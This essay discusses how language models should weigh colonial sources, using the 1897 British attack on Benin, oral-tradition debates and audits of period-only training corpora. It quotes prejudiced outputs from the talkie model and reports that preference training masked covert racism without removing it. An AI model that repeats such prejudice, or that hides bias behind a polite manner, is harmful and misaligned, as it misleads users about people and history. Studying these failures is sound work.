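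Copyists sometimes check a report before reprinting it. Suppose an editor occasionally asked a ship's captain, and so would have run a true report 90% of the time and a false one 75% of the time. His reprint has a ratio of 1.2, which raises the total from 4 to 4.8. A second report from somebody who had never seen the first, and had no reason to help the consul, might have a ratio of 4. With that report instead of the reprint, the total would be 16, or a probability of 94%.

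Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. If two accounts have the same odd phrase or the same impossible number, and the later one adds no new detail, it is safer to treat them as one. Holwell's figure of 146 prisoners in the Black Hole of Calcutta came to look well attested because later accounts copied it. Modern critics of empire copy one another too, and forty web pages that quote the same historian count as one source. Researchers have tested whether repetition also sways language models.

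A model should consider both closeness and interest when estimating a single ratio for each report. Multiplying separate ratios for closeness and interest would count the same report twice. The model should use another ratio only when it has fresh evidence.

### Who could have objected

The lack of a challenge is some evidence for a claim, but only if people who would have known it was false heard it and could reply. Suppose the consul's complaint appeared in a Lagos newspaper that friends of the chiefs read. There might be a 70% chance that somebody objected in a surviving source if the complaint was false, and a 10% chance if it was true. Finding no objection would then be three times as likely if the complaint was true as if it was false (0.9/0.3).

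Suppose instead that the complaint went to London in a confidential dispatch. The chance of a surviving objection might be 5% if the complaint was false and 1% if it was true. Finding no objection would then give a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence that the complaint was true. Colonial archives contain a great many claims like this one.

The same reasoning applies when there is no record of an event at all, as in the Tasmanian dispute over massacres. Let *d* be the chance that a record would exist, and that historians would have found it, if the event had happened. Starting from even odds, and assuming that nobody would invent a record of an event that never took place, the probability after finding no record is:

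(1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*)

Suppose an event seems 50% likely to have happened, but the official records don't mention it. If officials would have recorded such an event 20% of the time, the probability that it happened drops to 44%. If they would have recorded it 95% of the time, the probability drops to 5%. So a ship's absence from a harbour master's list can be strong evidence that it never arrived, while a magistrate's failure to record a killing by his friends is very weak evidence that it didn't happen.

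The philosopher John Lange proposed a similar test in 1966. A writer's silence suggests that an event didn't happen only if the writer meant to list every event of that kind and wouldn't have overlooked this one. Marco Polo's silence about tea and foot-binding fails this test because he wasn't writing a complete list of Chinese customs, and most historians still think he went to China.

Destroyed files also lower *d*. If officials would have noted an event 95% of the time but half of the files later burned, *d* is 47.5%, and finding no record lowers belief only from 50% to 34%. If officials burned nine in ten of the files on that subject, as a government hiding abuse might, belief falls only to 48%.

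### Benin in 1897

The British attack on Benin is a good test case because British officials, traders, accused chiefs and Edo historians all left accounts of it.

Benin was the kingdom of the Edo people, in what is now southern Nigeria. In 1892 the British vice-consul Henry Galway visited and obtained a treaty that promised British protection and free trade. The king, or Oba, Ovonramwen, continued to control trade, and European firms on the coast complained that he was stopping it. In January 1897 the acting consul-general, James Phillips, set out for Benin City with eight other Europeans and more than 200 African carriers, although the Oba had asked him to wait until a festival was over.

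On January 4, soldiers from Benin ambushed the party. They killed Phillips, six of the other Europeans and many of the carriers. Six weeks later a British force of about 1,200 men captured the city. Much of it burned, and the troops and officials took thousands of brass and ivory works, now usually called the Benin Bronzes. In September the consul-general, Ralph Moor, put the Oba and several chiefs on trial. He had chiefs executed and exiled the Oba to Calabar, where the Oba died in 1914.

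In November 1896, Phillips asked the Foreign Office for permission to depose the Oba with about 400 troops, adding that he hoped to find enough ivory in the palace to pay for the operation. But after his death, officials described the journey as a peaceful mission. Alan Boisragon, one of the two European survivors, gave the same account in *The Benin Massacre* (1897) and wrote that the party had left its revolvers locked in boxes.

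Phillips's letter is an admission against interest and excellent evidence that he wanted to depose the Oba, since it damages the official story and he had no reason to invent the wish. But he was writing to superiors who worried about money, and the remark about ivory was a selling point, so it is poor evidence of how much ivory the Oba had.

The letter also doesn't show what he meant to do in January. He had planned to go in February with soldiers, but he went early, without them, and before the Foreign Office's answer could reach him. Some historians think he hoped to talk, and others think he was scouting the route or looking for a quarrel. The letter doesn't prove that London had already decided on conquest, either.

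Witnesses at Moor's trial testified that the Oba had argued against the ambush and that his chiefs went ahead anyway. Moor accepted this, and the Edo historian Jacob Egharevba told much the same story in *A Short History of Benin* (1934). The British court and the Edo historian look like good independent sources.

The witnesses' testimony and Egharevba's account are less independent than they look. The witnesses spoke through interpreters to an official who was both their judge and their new ruler. They named a chief called Ologbosere as leader of the attack, and he was easy to blame because he was still at large. When the British caught and tried him in 1899, he complained that the chiefs testifying against him had been at the meeting that chose him. Egharevba wrote after the British had restored the dynasty, and a story clearing the Oba suited the dynasty very well. He could also easily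 have known what witnesses had told the court.

However, Moor wanted the Oba out of the way, so it was inconvenient for him to find that the Oba had not ordered the killings. The story is probably right, but a model should still cite the source.

British officers described finding many sacrificed bodies in Benin City, most famously Reginald Bacon in *Benin: The City of Blood* (1897). Their accounts need support from other sources, because the officers had travelled together and the story helped to justify what they had done. Egharevba, who had no wish to blacken Benin's name, also wrote of human sacrifice, and so did European visitors long before anyone planned a conquest, so the practice is well established. Its scale is not well established, partly because some of the dead may have been sacrificed in a last attempt to stop the approaching army.

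British reports on Benin City name the officers who died but mostly give only a round number for the carriers. Nobody counted the Edo dead. Officers had little reason to count them, so we can infer almost nothing from the missing count about how many died.

| Claim | Who vouches for it | How a model should put it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers from Benin killed Phillips and most of the Europeans with him | British survivors and Benin witnesses | As fact |
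| Phillips had asked to depose the Oba | Phillips, in his own letter | As fact |
| Benin practised human sacrifice | British officers, earlier visitors and Edo historians | As fact, with the scale in dispute |
| Britain attacked in order to punish the ambush and end human sacrifice | British officials; many historians put more weight on trade | As the official reason, next to the evidence about trade |
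| The Oba opposed the ambush | Witnesses at a British trial, and a later Edo history | As probable, with the source |
| Phillips came in January only to talk | British officials and Boisragon | As their claim, next to the November letter |
| The fire that destroyed much of the palace was an accident | British officers | As their claim |
| Few people died in the city | Nobody in a position to know | Not at all; the number is unknown |

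An answer that meets the standard can still be short. For example:

On January 4, 1897, soldiers from Benin ambushed a British party and killed the acting consul-general, James Phillips, six other Europeans and many African carriers. British officials called the mission peaceful, but weeks earlier Phillips had asked for permission to depose the Oba. Witnesses at a later British trial testified that the Oba had opposed the ambush. Britain captured Benin City in February, exiled the Oba and took thousands of artworks, and nobody counted the Edo dead.

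The short answer above makes no moral judgement, but users will ask for one, and it then helps to know what people thought at the time. In 1871 the prime minister, William Gladstone, told Parliament that he deeply regretted the removal of treasures from Maqdala in Ethiopia, which British troops had looted three years before. Some Victorians therefore disapproved of looting themselves, which is relevant when people object, as they sometimes do, that accounts like this judge the Victorians by modern values. A model can report that disapproval, and what people in Benin thought where a source exists, without implying that everyone in 1897 agreed. It should be equally careful with human sacrifice, and explain what it meant to the people who practised it as well as what horrified the officers.

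### Testing an oral tradition

Egharevba relied heavily on what older people told him, and there is little other evidence for much of Africa's past. Many colonial historians dismissed such evidence. The Belgian historian Jan Vansina did more than anyone to change this, with a book published in French in 1961 and rewritten as *Oral Tradition as History* in 1985. He distinguished oral history, in which people describe events from their own lifetimes, from oral tradition, which has passed through at least one generation.

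Vansina wanted historians to test a tradition about as strictly as they would test a document:

- **How did people pass it on?** A royal poem that specialists memorised word for word usually changes less than a story that each teller puts in his own words.
- **Who told it, and to whom?** A family's story about its land will be different in front of a rival family.
- **Do separate groups agree?** Versions from communities with little contact are worth more than ten versions from one village.
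- **Has a book got into it?** Tellers sometimes learn parts of a tradition from a missionary's pamphlet or a school history, and a researcher who collects it later may think he has found independent support for the pamphlet.
- **Does other evidence fit?** Archaeology, place names, language and foreign documents can all help.

He also noticed that traditions tend to contain a lot about recent generations and the founding of a people, but much less about the time between. This "floating gap" moves forward as the years pass. The gap makes traditions a poor source of dates.

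His critics thought that even careful testing left in too much unreliable material. Jack Goody and Ian Watt gave the most awkward example in 1963. British officials first wrote down the founding story of Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. In that version, the founder had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of the state's seven divisions. Two divisions then disappeared. When researchers recorded the story again about sixty years later, the founder had five sons. Goody and Watt concluded that oral societies tend to adjust their accounts of the past to fit the present.

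David Henige made a related argument about dates in *The Chronology of Oral Tradition* (1974), showing that people had stretched or shortened many lists of kings. In 1997 Stefan Eisenhofer argued that Egharevba's list of Benin's early Obas owed a good deal to books and to the politics of the colonial period.

Vansina replied that traditions also preserve things that no longer make sense to the people who tell them, which shouldn't happen if the tellers constantly rewrite the past. Both sides have a point, and the likelihood ratio is a reasonable way to account for both. A story about seven sons that explains why there are seven chiefs would exist whether or not there had been seven sons, so its ratio is close to 1. A story that embarrasses the ruling family, or keeps a detail that nobody can explain, deserves a much higher ratio. Written records have the same weakness, since a governor's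 official history of his own colony also justifies who is in charge.

### Oral histories in the Delgamuukw case

In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, Canadian judges had to decide how much weight oral histories deserve. Hereditary chiefs of the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en peoples claimed about 58,000 square kilometres of the province. Much of their evidence came from the *adaawk*, the formal histories of Gitxsan houses, and the *kungax*, the songs and histories of the Wet'suwet'en.

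The trial judge, Allan McEachern, let witnesses present this evidence but gave it almost no independent weight in his 1991 judgment. He thought the histories mixed fact with belief, lacked detail about particular land, and could do little more than confirm other evidence. He relied more readily on the papers of William Brown, a Hudson's Bay Company trader who had reached the area in 1822, and he rejected the chiefs' claim to ownership.

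The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial in 1997. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer pointed out that McEachern's objections applied to oral histories in general, so by McEachern's reasoning no court could ever give one independent weight. Lamer held that courts had to place oral histories "on an equal footing" with the historical documents they were used to. The Court didn't find that the *adaawk* were true or that the chiefs owned the land, and the new trial never took place.

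In Bayesian terms, McEachern had given a whole class of evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1 without checking each item. The Supreme Court told judges to examine the items individually. Evidence can be on an equal footing without deserving equal weight, as the Court made clear in *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001). It rejected a Mohawk claim to a right to bring goods across the US border duty-free, because there was so little evidence of an old trade across the St Lawrence River. The Court held that judges must not undervalue Indigenous evidence, but must not strain it to support more than it reasonably can.

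Courts have to reach a decision and work with legal burdens of proof, so their rules don't fully apply to a language model. But the basic idea still applies, and a model shouldn't trust the trader's journal just because it is written down, or the *adaawk* just because colonial officials ignored it.

An *adaawk* belongs to a particular house, whose members have a say in who recites it and when. If a model retells one as "what the Gitxsan believe", it omits the source and may ignore the house's wishes. "Egharevba wrote in 1934" is also better than "the Edo believe" because Ologbosere's descendants may not agree with the palace. If no source exists for what a community thought, a model should not invent a view for it, since an invented Indigenous viewpoint would be as false as an invented dispatch.

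### What companies and governments ask of models

AI companies publish rules on how their models should handle contested questions, mostly with current politics in mind. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should describe significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The rules also warn against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. They deal fairly well with the worry that naming each party's account will lead a model to treat a well-supported claim and a baseless one as equals. For example, a model following them would not present a claim that British forces took nothing from Benin alongside the accounts of officers who wrote about what they took.

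"Acceptance" is the problem, since a claim can become accepted because people copied it, and for a long time the consul's version was often the only one British readers had met. When the accepted view conflicts with the evidence, as it often does in colonial history, a model should go by the evidence. The preference for views backed by "reliable sources" needs similar care, because a reader who takes that phrase to mean printed books will repeat McEachern's mistake.

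Several of the document's examples are useful for colonial subjects. One concerns the *jirga*, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI marks down an answer that calls it a tribal council that modern courts should probably replace, and prefers one that explains what it does, why people value it and what critics object to. The second approach is also a decent way to describe the Oba's court.

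On moral questions a model should usually set out the different views without choosing between them, but it should clearly call slavery and genocide wrong. It can do so and still be careful about the facts, because being sure that slavery was wrong doesn't help it work out whether Phillips meant to fight in January 1897.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI updated these rules to clarify how models should treat false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Many questions about colonial history contain such a premise. The question "Why did the chiefs close the river without cause?" includes the consul's opinion that they had no cause, and a model that only supplies reasons has accepted that opinion.

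Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", and to prefer neutral terms. British writers called the January killings the "Benin massacre" and the February invasion a "punitive expedition". A model that repeats both labels adopts the British vocabulary, even if it gets every date right. It would be fairer to call the killings an "ambush" and the invasion an "attack".

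Claude should also avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis, which comes close to banning perspectival skew. It should hold beliefs with no more confidence than the evidence supports, even where official bodies disagree. It should not give vague answers to avoid controversy, such as responding to every question about Benin with "historians disagree."

In a 2026 post about elections, Anthropic wrote that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. That is sensible for two parties' health policies. But if a developer took it to mean giving two accounts of an ambush equal space, it could produce the false balance that a proportional rule avoids. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, since it also asks for factual accuracy. Still, colonial history is often both political and factual, so developers should decide in advance which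 rule comes first.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, also directs Claude to present a requested argument as the case its defenders would make, and to end with opposing views or disputes about the evidence. Claude may also decline to give a one-word verdict on a contested figure. So if a user asks for the best defence of the 1897 attack, Claude should write one and then mention something like Phillips's letter.

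Models that are even-handed about current politics may not be even-handed about colonial history. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports high scores for even-handedness, but the test mainly covered current American politics, and the company states that it did not assess international political contexts. Businesses that build on these models can also change how balanced they are by default. Anthropic gives the example of turning off balanced perspectives for debate practice, and OpenAI lets developers set a point of view for their own products. A museum's chatbot could therefore follow the museum's account of how it got its bronzes without visitors knowing.

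In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that set two principles for the models the US government buys. Under the truth-seeking principle, models must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. When Fortune (2025) reported on Anthropic's even-handedness post, the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", so companies were writing about neutrality under some political pressure.

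The first principle fits colonial history very well. A model follows it, for example, by admitting that nobody counted the dead in Benin City. The second is harder to apply, because the order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its list of objectionable concepts, and a historian may need both to explain why officials wrote what they did. A cautious developer might train a model to avoid the subject of racism in colonial government, but that would conflict with the first principle, since officials often stated their racial views openly in documents they signed. The safest course under either principle is to report what a named official wrote and when, and to keep the evidence for a motive separate from any judgement of it.

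## Checking the training text and what it does to a model

Company rules set out how a model should treat competing accounts, but a model can only draw on accounts that were in its training text. Anyone who has that text can check whose accounts it contains. The work is tedious, and the data field that matters most for colonial history is usually blank.

### How to audit a collection

An auditor can't read all of the training text, so they have to work from a sample. They should sample by word rather than by document, because a model learns from words and documents vary enormously in length. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled about 3.1 billion words of Polish print from 1800 to 1918. Books and pamphlets made up 2% of the scanned documents but 10% of the text. If an auditor picks random points in the text and looks up the document around each one, each type of document will be sampled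 in proportion to its share of the text.

If the auditor reads 400 random passages and finds none by a colonised writer, the true share could still be up to 0.75%, using the rule of thumb that the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size. In a collection of 54 billion word fragments, that would be about 400 million fragments, or a few thousand books. Random sampling can show that colonised writers are rare, but to find them the auditor needs to search deliberately through mission presses, publishers in Lagos or Madras, and lists of known authors. The auditor should report those results separately, so that nobody mistakes them for the overall share.

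Each sampled document needs a short record. For the invented consul's dispatch about the closed river, as the government reprinted it in 1887, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Writer's role | Consul, who wanted a gunboat |
| Others whose words it reports | A trader, unnamed |
| Place of writing; place of publication | West African coast; London |
| Date of events; of writing; of this edition | 1886; 1886; 1887 |
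| Language | English |
| Genre | Official correspondence |
| Account it repeats | The consul's report of the closure |
| Colonised people | Mentioned, not quoted |

Place and date each need several entries because catalogues often give only one, and it may be the wrong one. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *A Language Model from 1913* that their library data dated some series by the year the series began. Later volumes of a US House of Representatives journal that started in 1789 therefore got past their 1913 cutoff, and an early version of their model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The same error could date a modern editor's introduction to the 1880s.

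Modern place names can also hide who ruled a place at the time. Kocur sorted the Polish documents by the borders of 1914, which put 62% of them in Austria-Hungary and 23% in the Russian Empire. Labeling them "Poland" would have been much less useful. For the same reason, an auditor of colonial text should write "Gold Coast, under British rule" instead of "Ghana".

The auditor should also look at what cleaning removed. Kocur's software dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, which is a quick way to remove scanning errors. Those lines held 52% of all the digits in the text, so the cleaned version kept less of the tables and price lists. In a fur trader's account books, a filter like this could delete the record of who owed what and leave the trader's opinions.

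### Why the author's role is the hardest field

A library catalogue normally gives an author's name but not their job, so someone has to look that up. This may be impossible for newspapers, because one issue can have dozens of writers, most of them unsigned, and the catalogue may list only the editor. In the Polish collection, 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals.

Names are a bad guide to who somebody was. An auditor who guessed from names would count Samuel Crowther, a Yoruba bishop, and Carl Christian Reindorf, a pastor from the Gold Coast, as Europeans.

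Developers sometimes delete evidence of who produced a text. Luo and colleagues removed publishers' details from title pages, and the credits of editors and shorthand writers from the trial reports of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Their reason was sensible: they wanted to keep later library and editorial notes out of a model that was supposed to contain no information from after 1913. But a shorthand writer's name is provenance, since it identifies who turned speech into text. Moving such lines to a separate file would be better than deleting them.

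"Unknown" has to be an allowed entry and will probably be common. Two people should also fill in the role separately for part of the sample. If they disagree on a fifth of the documents, a three-percentage-point gap between officials and missionaries means very little.

### Counting copies, and counting who wrote

Standard software for removing duplicates catches only some of the repeated text. Kocur's program cut each document into overlapping runs of five words, then looked for pairs of documents that shared an estimated 80% or more of their combined distinct runs. This removed 418 documents, or about 0.2% of the text. A second test checked a sample of 2,944 documents for partial copies. In about 6% of them, at least half of the five-word runs also appeared elsewhere in the collection.

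Neither test would reliably find the documents that repeat the consul's account. The sentence in his dispatch has six five-word runs, and the version in the government reprint has eight. They share two, which gives a score of 2/12, or about 0.17. The 1930s textbook sentence shares none with the dispatch, although its claim about the chiefs comes entirely from the consul. To count copies of an account, an auditor has to search for details that only a copyist would have, like Holwell's 146 prisoners, and group the documents by hand.

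Mentions of colonised people are much easier to count than text written by them, and the amounts can be very different. In the collection behind *TimeCapsule*, the word "India" appears 110,859 times, almost as often as "France", and Ireland, Egypt and China each come up more than 75,000 times. The paper says distant territories appear mostly as objects of administration, trade, missionary work or war. That is very plausible, but the paper gives no count to support it, and the name counts can't confirm it because a library full of Indian authors would also mention India often.

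The place counts look too low. The collection has about 16 billion words, so 148,223 mentions of London would be about one per 108,000 words, which is hard to believe for mostly British books. The counts are safer to use as a rough ranking than as totals.

### What is in the period-only collections

Researchers have described the text behind several period-only models, some in much more detail than others.

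| Model | Text | Largest known part |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913; 54 billion tokens (words or word fragments) | Books from Harvard Library, 97.68% of tokens |
| TimeCapsule | English, 1800–1875; 136,302 documents | Parliamentary and legal texts, 37% of documents |
| talkie | English, before 1931; 260 billion tokens | Unknown |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918; 294,369 documents | Scans from one library in Kraków, 79% of the text |

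Luo and colleagues, who trained TypewriterLM, describe its text as centred on the United States and Britain, and say that it does not represent records from other English-speaking regions. That may be slightly too strong. For a test of historical knowledge in *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for less familiar perspectives, apparently in the same Harvard collection, and found English books published in Bombay and Madras and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man. So the collection probably holds some writing by colonised people, though nobody has reported how much, and a book published in Bombay may be by a British judge.

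Periodicals make up another 16% of the documents in the TimeCapsule collection, and travel and geography about 2%. It is hard to tell from these genre labels how much of the collection concerns empire, because a report on a colonial war would count as parliamentary and a missionary's life as biography. "He", "him" and "his" appear 218 million times, against 43.7 million for "she" and "her", a ratio of about five to one. Pronouns show who the texts were about, so this ratio doesn't measure the share of women among the writers. *TimeCapsule* lists as a limitation that its sources are mainly printed works from the centre of the British Empire, with too little from working-class people, colonised people and oral traditions.

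The list of sources for talkie is much vaguer. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) lists books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, but doesn't give the share of each. When the model was released in April, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that anyone could download it and hoped the team would release the training text too. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, much of that text comes from the Harvard collection that also dominates TypewriterLM's training text. If the two models give the same answer about an African kingdom, a reader should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

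Kocur's documentation is the best of the four. It includes an identifier, source and size for every document, so others can repeat the audit. It also shows how one publication can create an apparent trend. When Kocur charted a change in Polish spelling by city and decade, the largest newspaper or magazine typically supplied nearly half of the examples behind each point. In a chart of attitudes to empire, one editor's retirement could similarly look like a change in public opinion.

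### What is known about commercial models

Outsiders cannot audit the leading commercial models in this way because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish a list of their training documents. They describe the data in broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed material. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template for this summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but has no field for an author's position, such as consul or chief.

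Testing a model's memory gives a little indirect evidence of what was in its training text. Underwood and colleagues took passages from 16 obscure old books, blanked out a rare name in each, and asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, to fill it in. The models got none right in 240 tries. This shows that they had not memorised those names, but the books could still have been in their training text, because models usually memorise only passages that appear many times. A model could fail the same test on a petition that survives in one scan, even if it had been trained on that petition.

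Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the training text of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini was written by colonised people. The companies may not know either, since someone would have to record each author's role to find out.

### What period-only models produce about race and empire

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth built Ranke-4B, another family of period-only models. *History LLMs* argues for such models on the grounds that knowledge of how events turned out cannot be removed from a general model, which makes it an unreliable guide to what people in 1913 expected. The paper also cites a warning from the researcher Ahmad that the survival of archives, choices about digitisation and the dominance of a few languages all shape period-only models, which can then reproduce colonial hierarchies.

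Little systematic evidence shows what these models produce on race and empire. Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM may generate offensive text, but they mostly tested it on general reasoning, instruction following and dated events. The main evidence from TimeCapsule is its map of word associations, where "progress" sits near "dominion" and "missionary".

The evidence on talkie is a few conversations. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. The answer was no, on the grounds that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. Another answer was that women are intellectually inferior to men. Neither answer is surprising given the training text, but two chosen examples can't show how often talkie produces such statements, or what it produces about colonial rule.

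Kocur did try to measure how often a model produces prejudiced text. He gave his largest model 2,577 openings from old Polish texts that named no national, ethnic or religious group, and let it continue. It named such a group in 320 of the continuations, or 12%. Kocur read 32 of these, chosen at random, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. That suggests a rate of about 1% of all continuations, but with so few readings, anything from 0.4% to 3% is reasonable. He also asked five modern language models to judge an earlier set of continuations, and the highest rate they gave was more than six times the lowest, which should worry anyone who plans to automate this kind of measurement.

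The rate depends heavily on the opening. After the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller version of the model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness, a stock figure of antisemitic writing at the time. The larger version wrote in the style of a population study and made up the numbers, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away. Although this material is Polish rather than colonial, a model trained on colonial reports could easily invent figures for a census of "natives". Invented figures in an official style are arguably more dangerous than an insult, because a reader may copy them down.

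Period-only models are also weak on plain facts, which makes them unsuitable for finding out what happened at Benin City in 1897. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about well-known events from before each model's cutoff. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct further detail for 6% of the events, and talkie did so for 35%.

Models trained on period text write in a period style, which makes their mistakes harder to spot. Two literature scholars who compared TimeCapsule's output with real Victorian prose mistook 45% of the genuine passages for machine writing. A historian who gets a quotation that sounds right from such a model still has to find the document it came from.

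### The dispute over talkie

The talkie team presents its model as "a language model from 1930". Polay and colleagues, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science, object to that description. The model's training text is printed, in English and easy to obtain, and most of it was probably written by white men of some standing. Because the chat page presents the model as representative of 1930, a casual user who reads that women are inferior may assume everybody thought so then.

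Farr had raised the problem five months before the release, when she met Levine and Radford and asked what they would include, what they would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps. Polay and colleagues write that the team treated these questions as outside the project's scope. The release report does say that adding other languages is a high priority, partly to represent more perspectives.

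Other evidence supports the complaint about the label. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested talkie before its release and is enthusiastic about it, asked it 100 times what year it was. He reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the median answer was about 1860. In one answer the current president was James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. When Breen asked 70 times about its profession, age and home, it overwhelmingly answered as a man, often in London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or "Gentleman".

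The chat version of talkie also has modern influences. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach it to converse, then had Anthropic's Claude grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour in ways that don't fit the period. An earlier version, for example, started answering in numbered lists. When talkie gives an opinion on race, the content very likely comes from the old text, but the confident, polite manner may come partly from the etiquette manuals and Claude.

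A question about schools in India shows why no single voice could be right. Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians had led the way in introducing Western education. They had founded the Hindu College well before Thomas Macaulay wrote his minute in favour of English schooling. In 1882, a colonial government commission had credited Macaulay's advocacy instead. Both texts are in English and date from before 1931, so Underwood and colleagues tell a model which writer to imitate before they ask the question. This is a much better way to use the model than asking for a single 1930 view.

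Defenders of these models mostly defend a separate decision, to leave prejudice in the text. Talkie's makers argue that removing it would distort the historical record. *TimeCapsule* calls its policy "archival honesty" and argues that a Victorian model without imperial assumptions would be useless for studying how those assumptions worked. This is a good argument. Guha and Stoler needed officials' exact words for the same reason.

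That argument is about what goes into a model, but Polay and colleagues also object to how talkie reaches the public. Talkie's team reportedly described the usual safety training as putting a thumb on the scale. Polay and colleagues rightly reply that choosing the text had already tipped it. After the release, the team added a filter that hides some answers behind a notice calling them "potentially inappropriate", with a button to show them anyway. The notice warns only that an answer may offend. A better one would say that the answer reflects a narrow range of published English writers, mostly from the nineteenth century.

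The critics write that complete answers need complete foundations, but they also explain that most of the missing sources were never printed or exist only as untranscribed handwriting, so developers who waited for a complete archive would never train anything. Polay and colleagues also attribute the belief in women's inferiority largely to the white elite, but a collection dominated by that elite can't show whether other people shared that belief.

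Kocur's compromise is probably the most sensible. He published his models with the prejudice left in and added a content warning and terms of use. He recommends against offering them to the public as a chatbot without a filter and a visible explanation, so a museum that wanted a "Victorian" guide for visitors would need both.

### Does the text cause the difference?

If a model trained only on period text produces imperial views and a modern chatbot doesn't, the training text may not be the reason, because the two differ in many other ways. The talkie team's "modern twin" helps isolate the effect of the text because it has the same design as talkie but learned from modern web pages.

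Underwood and colleagues measured how often talkie and its twin each gave a higher probability to a real historical answer than to false or modern-sounding alternatives. On fill-in-the-gap questions, talkie did so 40% of the time and its twin 18%. On passages written for a particular period and setting, the scores were 25% and 14%. The training text is by far the most likely cause of these gaps, but much of the effect may be style, since a model trained only on web pages will tend to give Victorian sentences a low probability whatever their content. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the twins on race or empire, although it would take few resources.

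Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing opinions in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They divided 593 bestselling novels by decade, from the 1950s to the 2010s, then fine-tuned three existing models (trained them further on a small set of new text) on each decade's books. Each fine-tuned version completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is..." 50 times per sentence, and GPT-4 sorted the answers by gender, race or religion.

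The answers changed with the decade of the books. In the answers from one model, Llama 3, the share of CEOs who were women rose from 8% in the 1950s version to 22% in the 2010s version, while the share of mathematicians who were Black fell from 28% to 6%. When the sentence was about who had defaced a monument, the culprit was Muslim in 22% of the 1950s answers and 48% of the 2010s answers.

Madhusudan and colleagues trace these biases mainly to the novels, partly because the three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. For example, all three made the nurse a woman about 70% of the time. But the models may all have associated nurses with women before fine-tuning, so this similarity is weaker evidence than the changes between decades, where the starting model was the same each time and only the books differed.

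Even so, the evidence for some of the trends is weak. Each sentence has only 50 answers, and the rise in female CEOs is from 4 answers to 11. The paper suggests that the September 11 attacks explain the increase in Muslim culprits in the 2000s, from 26% to 38%. But the figure was 18% for the version trained on novels from the 1970s and 36% for the 1980s version, so much of the change is probably noise. Shuffling the novels between decades and training again would show how much.

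The study supports the general claim that changing the books a model is trained on can change its answers about groups of people. It is very indirect evidence about colonial records, though, because the books were modern fiction, mostly Western, and the answers varied less on race than on gender or sexual orientation. Fine-tuning also comes last and concentrates on a few books, so those books may change a model much more than they would as a tiny part of pretraining.

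Software can learn old attitudes from labels as well as from prose. *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* (Savage, 2025) describes software that was trained on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 to tag news stories, and one of the tags it learned was "blacks". A developer who trains a sorting tool on a colonial catalogue should expect it to learn labels such as "natives" and "tribes" in the same way.

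### From period-only models to general ones

A general model is trained on the colonial dispatches and on a century of argument against them, and post-training then changes how it answers. Models trained only on text from the period show how that text can affect a model when no later writing disputes it. They can't show how Claude or GPT-6 will answer questions about the Benin expedition, so researchers have to test those models directly.

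Training on more text can even make a model better at representing the past. When Underwood and colleagues had models write their own answers in the style of a particular period and setting, talkie's chat version scored 33 out of 100. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which were trained on plenty of modern text, scored about 71, and genuine period answers average 90. Talkie is a much smaller model, so this isn't a fair test of old text against new, but it suggests that a model can describe the past well without being ignorant of the present. The newer models still sometimes exaggerated the period details, with too many "thees" and overly pious women.

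A polite answer from a model that has been through post-training doesn't prove that the old associations have gone. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* reported that, as older models grew larger, their open racism decreased but their covert racism increased, and that training on human preferences masked the problem without removing it. Current models may be different, but it would still be unwise to infer from a chatbot's politeness that it weighs the chiefs' account fairly.

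### The missing experiment

None of this research tests in isolation whether adding colonised people's accounts to the training text changes whose account a model follows, which is what a developer most needs to know. Talkie and its twin share almost no training documents. The novels come from different decades, so their authors, subjects and vocabulary differ too.

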